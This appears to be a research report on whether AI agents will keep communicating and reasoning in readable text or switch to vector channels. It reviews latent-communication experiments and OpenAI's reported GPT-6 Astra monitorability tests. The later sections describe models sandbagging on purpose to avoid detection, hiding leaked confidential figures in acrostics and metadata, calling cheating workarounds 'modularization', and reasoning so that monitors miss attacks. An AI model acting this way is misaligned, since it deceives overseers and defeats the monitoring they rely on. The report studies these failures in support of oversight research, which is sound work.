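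The conditions that helped differ from those at the frontier, where developers train on hard problems and long answers. When the researchers trained the smaller model on hard mathematics problems, its final average score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Doubling the maximum length of its answers in training, from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29.

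The cause of the gain is also a little worrying. The gain came with less varied responses and more attention to the question, while the models, if anything, attended less to their reasoning when answering. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the text looks faithful but did not produce the answer. In a separate test, they changed the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The results agreed well with the main score for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

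All of this is about one model's written reasoning. None of the runs offered the model a vector channel or had it write to another agent. The finding is a reason to expect that text can stay useful where developers keep it, but it provides little evidence about whether they will keep it.

### A medium that every model shares

Text lets agents from different companies communicate regardless of how each company trains its models. Any coder that reads English can use the planner's sentence about parser.py, whatever its weights, the length of its vectors or the way it divides words into tokens. The common agent protocols already carry text.

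Agents from different companies might keep using text because their models already share it. If ten companies' models exchanged vectors directly, each model would need a converter for messages to each of the other nine. That makes 90 converters, and replacing one model would require replacing 18 of them. With a shared vector format, each model would need only one converter in and one out. But the companies would have to agree on the format, and each would have to refit its converters whenever it retrained its model, because retraining can change what the internal numbers mean. Text needs no separate converters because models learn to read and write it in pre-training. A note that the planner left in shared memory last month is also still readable to this month's version, while a stored vector may not be.

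Text even lets one model take over another's half-finished reasoning. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models take turns extending a single chain of thought. They trained one of them, Inkling-Small, alongside a frozen copy of itself, then paired it with larger models from other companies that it hadn't trained with. At every handover, the system converted the reasoning into text and then into the next model's tokens. On 96 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, with three attempts at each, pairing with Inkling-Small raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 percentage points. Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium thinking mode and 5.2 in its full mode.

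Some of that improvement may come from the procedure, which stopped the paired models and asked for an answer, while a model working alone had to reach one unprompted. The improvement also depends on how good the partner is. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 96.9 to 93.0 percent when Liang and colleagues paired it with an untrained, weaker model.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the complete reasoning of stronger ones. On average, the weaker models' accuracy came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' on competition mathematics and within 3.6 points on logic puzzles. Much of this could be copying, since complete reasoning usually contains the answer. When the weaker models saw part of the reasoning and had to answer the mathematics problems immediately, 94.5 percent of their first successes came after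 the text had stated the answer. But when they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88 percent of first successes came before the text stated the answer, so they were building on the reasoning as well as copying the answer.

Handovers between models can reduce accuracy. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), accuracy was 36 percent when Gemma-3-1B took over from Llama-3.1-70B a quarter of the way through, compared with 61 percent when the Llama model finished its own work. Gemma's much smaller size must explain some of the loss, but the paper also found that handovers generally worked better within a family of models than between families.

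The best objection to the shared-medium argument is that two companies with enough traffic between them might pay for a converter between their models, and a few experiments have connected different models this way. But the companies would have to rebuild the converter with each new model and accept outside input that neither could read. For most pairs of companies, the benefits don't seem worth these drawbacks.

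### A warning sign

One model can now write the reasoning and another the final answer, so if this stopped working, it could show that reasoning is no longer ordinary language. *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility* proposes a test based on this. If model A reasons better than model B, A's reasoning should lead to better answers whichever model writes them. But if both models answer better from their own reasoning than either does from the other's, each may be writing something that only it can use.

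A developer could run the same test on messages by replacing the coder with an equally capable model from another company. If the planner's messages helped its own copy much more than they helped the other model, the two copies might be using a private code. Outsiders can run these tests only where they can see the reasoning or the messages.

*Reasoning Relay* found a preference for models of the same family. Because models already differ in style, a single poor result would be weak evidence. A gap that widened from one release to the next would be stronger evidence. The test could also miss a gradual change. Wang and colleagues' model lost only three points when they switched off its feedback, so a model could do part of its reasoning in vectors and still produce text that another model can easily use.

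### Records, liability and debugging

Companies may prefer that their agents use text because it makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose one company's purchasing agent orders a thousand parts from another company's sales agent, but the buyer wanted a hundred. With text, both companies can look up which agent wrote the wrong number. With vectors, they would have to argue over how two different models interpreted a list of numbers, and one of those models may since have been retired. Customers in regulated businesses are likely to want readable records, and a supplier that may have to pay for a mistake also has a reason to keep them.

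Readable records can also be used against the company that keeps them, so liability doesn't always favour text. A customer might accept a summary or a signed order in English while the agents negotiated in vectors, which would record the agreement but not how the agents reached it. These commercial reasons for using text are plausible, but no source measures how much business a developer would lose by ignoring them.

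The evidence on debugging is mostly anecdotal. A comment on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes the writer nostalgebraist, who switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task "not because it was 'smarter'" but because it was much easier to write good prompts for. The commenter sees this as a sign that visible reasoning makes a model more useful to buyers. Developers also use the text. According to the post itself, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block misuse, depend on monitoring what a model writes, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on written reasoning about how to respond.

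The same commenter thinks readable reasoning could also make models more capable. A model could review its own reasoning, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake" at the right place and continue from there. If the revised version led to a better answer, the developer could train on it. The post's author replied that a neuralese model might eventually learn to reflect on its hidden states too, but that this might be much harder.

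### Copies inside one company

These reasons to keep using text are weakest between copies of one model, which need no converter and whose messages outsiders never read. A company often replaces its models and may run large and small ones together, which gives text some of the advantage it has between companies. But the company controls both ends of the channel and can refit its converters before each release.

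The remaining reason to keep text is that the company's own staff can use the messages to check safety and find faults. The safety value may not outweigh a large gain in capability, though the post's author takes some hope from the joint statement by Korbak and colleagues in favour of monitorability. Debugging is a stronger reason, because a company that loses it is directly harmed. Stored text also lets engineers restart an agent from the point where it went wrong. With hidden-state feedback, the text alone no longer reproduces the agent's internal state exactly, although in a small test by Wang and colleagues three parallel passes rebuilt it to within about 1.2 percent. A company could let its agents exchange vectors in normal use and make them write text only while engineers look for a fault, but the fault might not appear when the agents are writing.

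## How much do agents gain in experiments by exchanging vectors instead of text?

In published experiments, agents that exchange vectors usually finish several times faster than agents that exchange long texts, and they often score a few percentage points higher. A company would weigh these gains when deciding whether to let copies of its model stop writing to each other in English. But the accuracy gains shrink under fairer comparisons, and much of the speedup comes from replacing long messages with short ones, which a developer could also try in text.

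Three systems cover the main designs in Liu's survey. Interlat sends hidden states, Cache-to-Cache sends key-value caches between different models, and LatentMAS shares caches among copies of one model. All three replace text messages between agents. LatentMAS and a compressed version of Interlat also replace the sender's written reasoning, so their results reflect the combined effect of both changes. Liu declines to rank such systems by their published figures because the models, hardware and baselines differ.

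### What the agents send

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system with one sender and one receiver. The sender writes a plan in ordinary text, and the system saves the sender's last hidden state at every token. A small trained network called an adapter converts these vectors into a form the receiver can use, and the receiver gets them instead of the words. Du and colleagues also train the receiver to respond differently to vectors from the right task and vectors from the wrong one. In the compressed version, a specially trained sender skips the text and produces as few as eight vectors by feeding its hidden state back in.

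The Interlat experiments used models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 20 steps to finish a chore. The system depends heavily on its training. Without its adapter, success on familiar chores fell from 70 percent to 4 percent.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two models that have both read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, converts the sender's cache and adds it to the receiver's, and a learned switch selects which layers to change. The two models themselves are unchanged. The main tests used multiple-choice questions, with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the receiver and models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters as senders. In the text version, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read.

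*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which needs no training because every agent is a copy of the same model. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each takes up to 80 steps of thought by feeding its last hidden state back in, through a fixed matrix that makes the vector resemble an ordinary input. It then passes its entire cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text. In a second arrangement, specialists in mathematics, science and code each report to a summarizer. The text teams have the same roles, but every agent passes on its full chain of thought in writing.

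| | Interlat | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3-0.6B receiver, three senders | Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B), Llama 3 (3B, 8B) |
| Tasks | Household chores, competition mathematics | Four multiple-choice benchmarks | Nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and code |
| Text baseline | Model fine-tuned on full text plans | Untrained hand-off of a written analysis | Same team passing full chains of thought |
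| Accuracy compared with text | +3.3 points on familiar chores and +0.5 on new ones (7B); −1.5 on mathematics | +3.1 to +5.4 points | +1.5 points in sequence, +0.8 with a summarizer (Qwen3) |
| Text saved | Plan of about 440 tokens becomes 8 vectors | About 80 tokens per message in the timed example | 71% to 84% of output tokens |
| Speed-up | 24× for producing the message, compared with full-length vectors | 1.5× to 14× | About 4× |

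In Zou and colleagues' tables, LatentMAS is more accurate than text by an average of only 1.5 percentage points when agents work in sequence and 0.8 points with a summarizer, across 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models for each arrangement. The average gains they highlight are larger, at 2.8 and 4.6 percent.

### How good were the text baselines?

Interlat's advantage over text depends on which text system it is compared with. With the 7-billion-parameter model, exchanging vectors gave 70.5 percent success on familiar chores. Replacing the vectors with the text of the plan in the same system gave 64.3 percent, but fine-tuning a model on full text plans gave 67.1 percent. On new chores, the fine-tuned text model came within half a percentage point of Interlat. On MATH overall, it scored higher than Interlat, at 38.4 percent compared with 36.9 percent.

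Interlat scored higher on the hardest MATH problems, 15.8 percent to 15.1. Du and colleagues suggest that vectors help there because they let the model keep several lines of reasoning open, whereas text commits it to one. A difference of 0.7 percentage points is weak support for that explanation.

Cache-to-Cache has a less even comparison. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples, while the models in the text version got no training in how to write or read useful messages. A control experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. Averaged over the four benchmarks, with the smallest sender, the accuracies were:

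- 37.0 percent for the receiver alone
- 41.5 percent for the receiver after fine-tuning, with no sender
- 42.6 percent for text messages
- 46.4 percent for a fuser connecting the receiver to an identical copy of itself
- 48.0 percent for a fuser connecting it to a different model

The receiver therefore gained 9.5 of its 11 points without input from a different model. Fu and colleagues take the remaining 1.5 points as evidence that models contribute complementary knowledge. That seems right, but most of the benefit apparently came from giving the receiver a trained extra pass over the question. A company could try to get the same benefit inside one model and keep the messages between agents in text.

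LatentMAS makes a fairer comparison because it gives no special training to either the agents that exchange vectors or those that exchange text. However, the differences are small enough that they might not replicate. Its largest gains on the AIME mathematics competition are about 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zou and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the messages from that of the reasoning by having agents reason in text but pass caches instead of text. Accuracy was 90.1 percent on grade-school mathematics, 68.0 on programming and 71.2 on medical questions, compared with 92.3, 69.5 and 75.0 for the all-text team. Changing only the messages therefore seems to have made the team slightly worse. The gain appeared only when the agents also reasoned in vectors. The experiment covers one model and three benchmarks, but it is the most relevant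 comparison for a rule that applies to messages but not to private reasoning.

They also tried the reverse, with reasoning in vectors and messages in text, and accuracy fell to 85.5, 66.4 and 65.9 percent. However, each message was just the last 128 tokens an agent produced, which is a poor substitute for asking the agent to write a short message.

### Where the time goes

In theory, vectors could save far more than these experiments found. Zou and colleagues assume that a hidden state is built from as many independent features as it has numbers, each of which is present, absent or reversed. For Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, expressing one vector in text would then take at least

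2,560 × log 3 / log 152,000 ≈ 236 tokens.

Like the bandwidth figures that forecasters cite, this is a count of what a vector could hold. The measured speed-up was about 4.

In Fu and colleagues' timings, Cache-to-Cache is faster than text mainly because the sender doesn't have to write out a message. In one pairing, the text version took 1,596 milliseconds per question, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing an 80-token analysis. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds. Reading the analysis raised the receiver's reading time only from 27 to 32 milliseconds, because a model reads all the tokens of a message in parallel. So although Liu estimates that text roughly doubles the arithmetic for a message, since the receiver must process it again, that extra processing adds little delay.

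At 16.4 milliseconds per token, sending a message of n tokens would take about 284 + 16.4n milliseconds in total. Text would take as long as the cache at about ten tokens. The planning agent's note about parser.py, at roughly 16 tokens, would take about 550 milliseconds, or 1.2 times as long as the cache. A note that short might not help the receiver as much as the full analysis did, so a company would have to measure accuracy too. The 14-fold speed-up also reflects message length, because that sender had no training in following instructions and wrote far too much.

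Interlat's 24-fold speedup compares two kinds of vector message. The full-length message took 9.19 seconds to produce, and a message of eight vectors took 0.39 seconds. The full message runs to about 440 tokens, so each token took about 0.02 seconds, compared with about 0.05 seconds for each of the eight vectors. Du and colleagues' specially trained sender halved the time per vector to 0.025 seconds, which is still no faster than a token. The whole saving therefore came from making the message shorter.

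Vectors would still be worthwhile if eight of them worked as well as a long plan. With the trained sender, the agent succeeded on 66.4 percent of familiar chores, close to the fine-tuned text model's 67.1 percent. On new chores it succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 62.2 percent for an agent that received no message. The margin of error is about two points, so the eight vectors may have made no difference on new chores.

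The token savings reported for LatentMAS don't count the steps its agents take in vectors. In the arrangement with a summarizer, the reported total is exactly what the last agent wrote. Counting the vector steps wouldn't reduce the savings much. On grade-school mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, the LatentMAS team working in sequence wrote 644 tokens, compared with 3,324 for the text team. Adding 80 vector steps for each of the three earlier agents brings the total to 884, still 73 percent less than the text team's.

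A company could save more time by using one agent than by having several exchange vectors. When its agents ran in sequence, LatentMAS was slower than a single model in 21 of the 24 Qwen3 comparisons, though it was more accurate in all of them. It is unclear whether the extra accuracy came from communication.

### Does the receiver use what the message contains?

A direct test of whether the information in a message helps the receiver is to substitute a message about a different problem. If the receiver does just as well, the information wasn't what helped. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an audit of this kind in arguing that final accuracy cannot show what a vector channel transmits.

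In that audit, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, intercepted the caches in LatentMAS. They ran the last agent with the right message, with a message from another problem and with none, and split the overall effect into two parts:

(right message − no message) = (other message − no message) + (right message − other message).

The overall change in accuracy combines the effect of receiving any message at all with the effect of the message's content. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-4B, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, so the right message lowered accuracy by 1.0 point overall. With Qwen3-8B, receiving any message raised accuracy by 4.0 points and the content lowered it by 2.3, for an overall gain of 1.7 points.

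On harder mathematics, the smaller model gained 15.0 points and the larger model gained 10.0. Receiving any message at all accounted for 8.3 points of the smaller model's gain and 8.1 of the larger model's. Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 problems per test, so the reversal between model sizes may be noise. Still, their results show that two sizeable effects can add up to a total near zero.

They also let the receiver write itself a vector message using the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, this worked at least as well as receiving the other agents' message. For Qwen3-8B on the harder set, the receiver scored 10 points higher with the other agents' message than with its own, with an uncertainty range of 2.5 to 20 points.

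Cheng, Das and Ramnath ran a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), with 500 questions per condition and five runs of each. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 percent with the right cache, 93.7 with the wrong one and 93.0 with none. Zou and colleagues had reported 81.1 percent for a single model and 93.8 for LatentMAS. The two papers used different questions, but the agent that received no cache still had the last agent's instructions from LatentMAS, which may account for much of the improvement over a single model.

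Across seven tests with Qwen3 models, a cache of vectors from the right question improved accuracy over one from a different question by less than 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues claim. Only one test showed a detectable benefit, of 1.5 points. On medical questions, accuracy was 64.2 percent without a cache, 75.2 percent with the right cache, and 74.8 percent with one from a different question. Having a cache helped partly because of formatting, since the scoring program could not read 554 of 2,500 answers without a cache, compared with 34 with the right one. On science questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 95.6 percent without a cache to about 88 percent with either the right or the wrong one.

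The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary information. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word, and asked the receiver about one of them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly when the cache contained the relevant facts. When it didn't, the model got about 24 percent right, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. This shows that caches can carry information the receiver needs.

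The facts fit on four short lines, and text conveyed them at least as accurately as vectors did. Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly when the facts were written into its prompt. The 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo got 84 to 86 percent right from the cache and at least 99.8 percent from the text. Cheng and colleagues included the text only to confirm that the questions were answerable, and did not compare the two methods on cost or speed.

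Cache-to-Cache did badly on the same test. With Qwen2.5-7B sending to Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored 23 percent whether the cache held the right facts or the wrong ones, and rewriting the facts as ordinary prose did not help. The receiver was much larger than the one in Fu and colleagues' main tests, and Cheng and colleagues tried only one released version, so their audit does not refute the benchmark gains. The audit is consistent with the control in which a model got most of the benefit from a copy of itself.

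Interlat passed a similar test in its own paper, where vectors from the wrong task lowered success on familiar chores from 70.5 to 61.4 percent, about the same as with no message. Some of that drop is expected because Du and colleagues trained the receiver to treat matched and mismatched vectors differently. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) treats the wrong-message test as necessary and adds a test of whether the message arrives while the receiver can still use it.

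### Would the gains hold for larger models and longer work?

The three original papers tested only openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are far more capable, so how the gain changes with model size matters more than any single score. For LatentMAS, it changed little. On the six benchmarks used for all three Qwen3 models, the average gain over agents exchanging text in sequence was 1.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.1 at 8 billion and 1.7 at 14 billion.

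Interlat's lead over fine-tuned text on new chores fell from 6.7 points with the smallest model to 0.5 and 0.1 with the two larger ones. With the smallest model, adding a second sender raised the lead to about 7.6 points when the two senders worked in sequence but lowered it to 4.0 when they worked in parallel. Cache-to-Cache also helps larger receivers less. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the larger receivers' stronger starting point and their overlap with what the sender knows. More knowledgeable senders have the opposite effect, because accuracy generally rose faster with the sender's size when models exchanged caches than when they exchanged text.

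These trends suggest that accuracy gains will stay small when the receiver could solve the task alone. They are weak evidence about long projects, because in most of these benchmarks every agent sees the whole question. In a long project, a planning agent may have read a thousand files that the coding agent has not. The experiment with invented facts suggests that sharing a cache could help in such cases, but it involved only four facts. The benchmarks may therefore understate the value of vectors for the work frontier developers most want to automate.

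Connecting models may also become easier. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that blends the caches of Qwen3 models of different sizes without any training. The method improved the receiving model and substantially shortened the wait for its first token compared with text. The models must have caches of the same dimensions, and the experiments used models that divide text into the same tokens. The method would therefore suit a company running large and small versions of one model better than two companies with unrelated models.

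### What a company could infer about its own costs

Liu thinks the field has settled on using text for what people need to check, such as a final answer or its justification, and vectors for the signals in between. Liu bases this on a review of research papers, not a count of commercial systems. Liu expects vectors to prevail when the agents are tightly coupled, the user doesn't need to see the message, the models share a vector space and delay is a serious constraint. Copies of one model working inside a company meet the first three conditions almost automatically.

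To estimate the saving, the company needs to know how much of its agents' time goes into writing messages. If that share is f, and vectors make this part k times faster, the whole job runs

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. With the fourfold speed-up from LatentMAS, agents that spend half their time writing to each other would work 1.6 times as fast. Agents that spend a tenth of their time on messages, and the rest reasoning, running tests or waiting for tools, would work only 1.08 times as fast. Teams in the LatentMAS experiments are near the favourable end, since the text versions do little except write out reasoning and pass it on.

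The company should also compare vectors with easier changes that keep the messages readable. It could ask for shorter messages, or remove agents whose messages can be replaced with wrong ones without changing the result. If the agents are copies of one model, it could also send the cache along with the text, so that the receiver doesn't have to process a long message again. It would then have to check that the cache matched the text in the log.

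Customers who rent a model over the internet usually can't switch its agents from text to vectors, because they have no access to its hidden states. Developers can, but they would lose the ability to read what the agents send each other when something goes wrong. Zou and colleagues partly address this with a debugging mode in which each agent writes a text answer while its vectors go to the next agent. On 100 mathematics problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' joint answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. But the text is a separate answer generated from the same starting point, not a translation of the vectors, and writing it uses up the time that the vectors saved.

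## Have frontier developers already traded legibility for performance?

At least one has, to a limited extent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, reportedly runs part of its network in a loop, which saves computing power and lets it think more before it writes anything. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's written reasoning was less useful to a monitor than its predecessor's. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from the loop, because models that are better at predicting text also need to write less, even without a loop. Almost all of this evidence concerns reasoning inside one model. OpenAI has reported little about messages between Astra agents, and what it has reported concerns text.

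### The report about Astra and OpenAI's reply

Two days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, and the commercial appeal was more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models at the time. The reported motive was therefore price, whereas forecasters had mostly stressed how much more information a vector can carry than a word.

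Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 reacted with an expletive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Hashim adds that some researchers wanted a norm that no company should ever give up monitorability for performance, so even a small step mattered to them.

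Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind.

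A model twice as deep as GPT-4 would still be far from neuralese in the strict sense, which has a threshold of 10,000 serial operations. It would exceed that threshold only if GPT-4 were more than ten times as deep as Qwen3-235B. Astra therefore still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, would be more useful. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as Sol, and Pachocki's single number doesn't show whether it is. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" and promised more detail about Astra's design later.

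### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement from the same day, lists the decline as one of its seven points.

In the main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as a monitor. The monitor answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint swayed its answer or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. It sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. As in the experiments by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, the score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior when it is present with how often it correctly rules it out when it is absent.

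When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and it also did worse when it saw everything. It did better when it saw only the actions, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics, image metadata and captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the leak but no less inclined to try.

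Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning. At the same effort setting, it produced shorter reasoning than Sol and more often produced none or almost none, so a monitor lacked the evidence it needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests but remained in two others. One of those two checked whether a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged such influence more often than Sol's did, so in this test the influence was disclosed more openly in the answers than in the reasoning.

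On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularization, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI did not consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Even so, a planning agent that used the same euphemism in a message would mislead a person reading the log. OpenAI tested only private reasoning here, not messages.

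The company also measured control over the chain of thought, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to hide a plan by leaving it out of its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, the model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

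### What happened when Astra tried to evade monitors

OpenAI ran further tests in which it told Astra to misbehave. In one, Astra had to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a sentence telling Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning at all. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

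Actions are less revealing when a model misbehaves by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11 percent of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, even with access to everything. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

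Astra did much worse at hiding thoughts that it had to write down. In each test, OpenAI gave it a programming task and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the numerical answer in the code. The mathematics problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. It could solve them while programming, but a monitor with full access detected the extra work every time.

OpenAI inferred from this that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs no written reasoning. That seems too strong, because a model can write down the innocent part of a plan and leave out its purpose. The planning agent in the calendar example could write pages of reasoning about date formats without mentioning that it had decided to make the failing test pass without fixing the program. The secret mathematics was easier to spot because no part of it belonged in the programming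 task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran its own tests before the launch. It estimated each model's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would need for mathematics problems that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The main results from both organizations were:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
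| Follows an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagging that a reasoning monitor catches when the model tries to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol. People can generally understand it, but it contains more unclear phrases, and preliminary evidence suggests that it becomes less legible in later turns of a long task. AISI did not test whether Astra successfully evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

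AISI also observed that up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries normally shown to outside users were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A developer can therefore make a model harder for outsiders to monitor without changing how it thinks, even if its own staff can read all of its reasoning.

### How much of the decline comes from the architecture?

OpenAI's system card doesn't estimate how much looping contributed to the decline. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It doesn't say the same of Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, which extra depth should improve most directly. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rose together, so a cause of one might indirectly contribute to the other.

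Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, which was a surprise. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a March 2026 study from OpenAI, had found that control was low in all the frontier models it tested and fell with more post-training. One possible explanation for the rise is that training rewarded how Astra's reasoning looked as well as its answers. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those cases, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind.

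For the ability to work without writing, there is a trend to compare Astra with. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. They stopped each model from reasoning in text before it answered. They then fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log(t / h))),

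where t is the time a person needs for a question, b is how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days, and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers had measured human times for only some benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for others. As a check, they replaced human time with the smallest number of reasoning tokens that the older reasoning model o3-mini needed for each question. On that scale, the horizon doubled every 437 days and reached about 1,500 tokens.

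Up to GPT-5.5, this trend was mildly reassuring about models' reliance on text. Earlier research had found that the time horizon for software tasks doubles every 182 days when models can reason in writing, about twice as fast as this trend. Ward and colleagues explain that most gains since GPT-4 came from written reasoning, so models were becoming more dependent on text for their best work even as they learned to do more without it.

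Astra is far above the trend. AISI's figure for Astra is about 8.6 times its figure for Sol (30.9 / 3.6), or about 3.1 doublings. At 373 days per doubling, that is more than three years of progress in one step. Ward and colleagues' trend would not reach about 25 minutes until 2030. The comparison is rough because AISI used only competition mathematics, while Ward and colleagues also covered coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. But even in the subject with the fastest growth, they found that the horizon took 246 days to double, so the jump would have taken about two years. AISI also warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

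Looping would explain only part of this jump if Sol was as deep as GPT-4, Astra is twice as deep, and the horizon grows in proportion to depth. It would then raise the horizon from 3.6 to 7.2 minutes, leaving a factor of 4.3 to be explained by other causes. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. In particular, a little extra depth might lengthen the horizon much more if it lets a model finish a calculation it would otherwise have to abandon halfway.

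OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published on 10 November, examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-written training data. Because monitorability is hard to measure directly, the researchers used models' capability without a chain of thought and their control over their chain of thought as proxies. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved capability without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

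Pretraining matters here through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually appear in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The link plausibly exists because written arguments skip steps, so a model sometimes has to work out the missing steps internally to predict the next line of a proof.

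draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to finished models that can do more without writing. The correlation alone can't separate prediction from size, since larger models usually predict better and also tend to have more layers. But it does suggest that a company could lose monitorability by doing what every company already does, which is to train a better base model.

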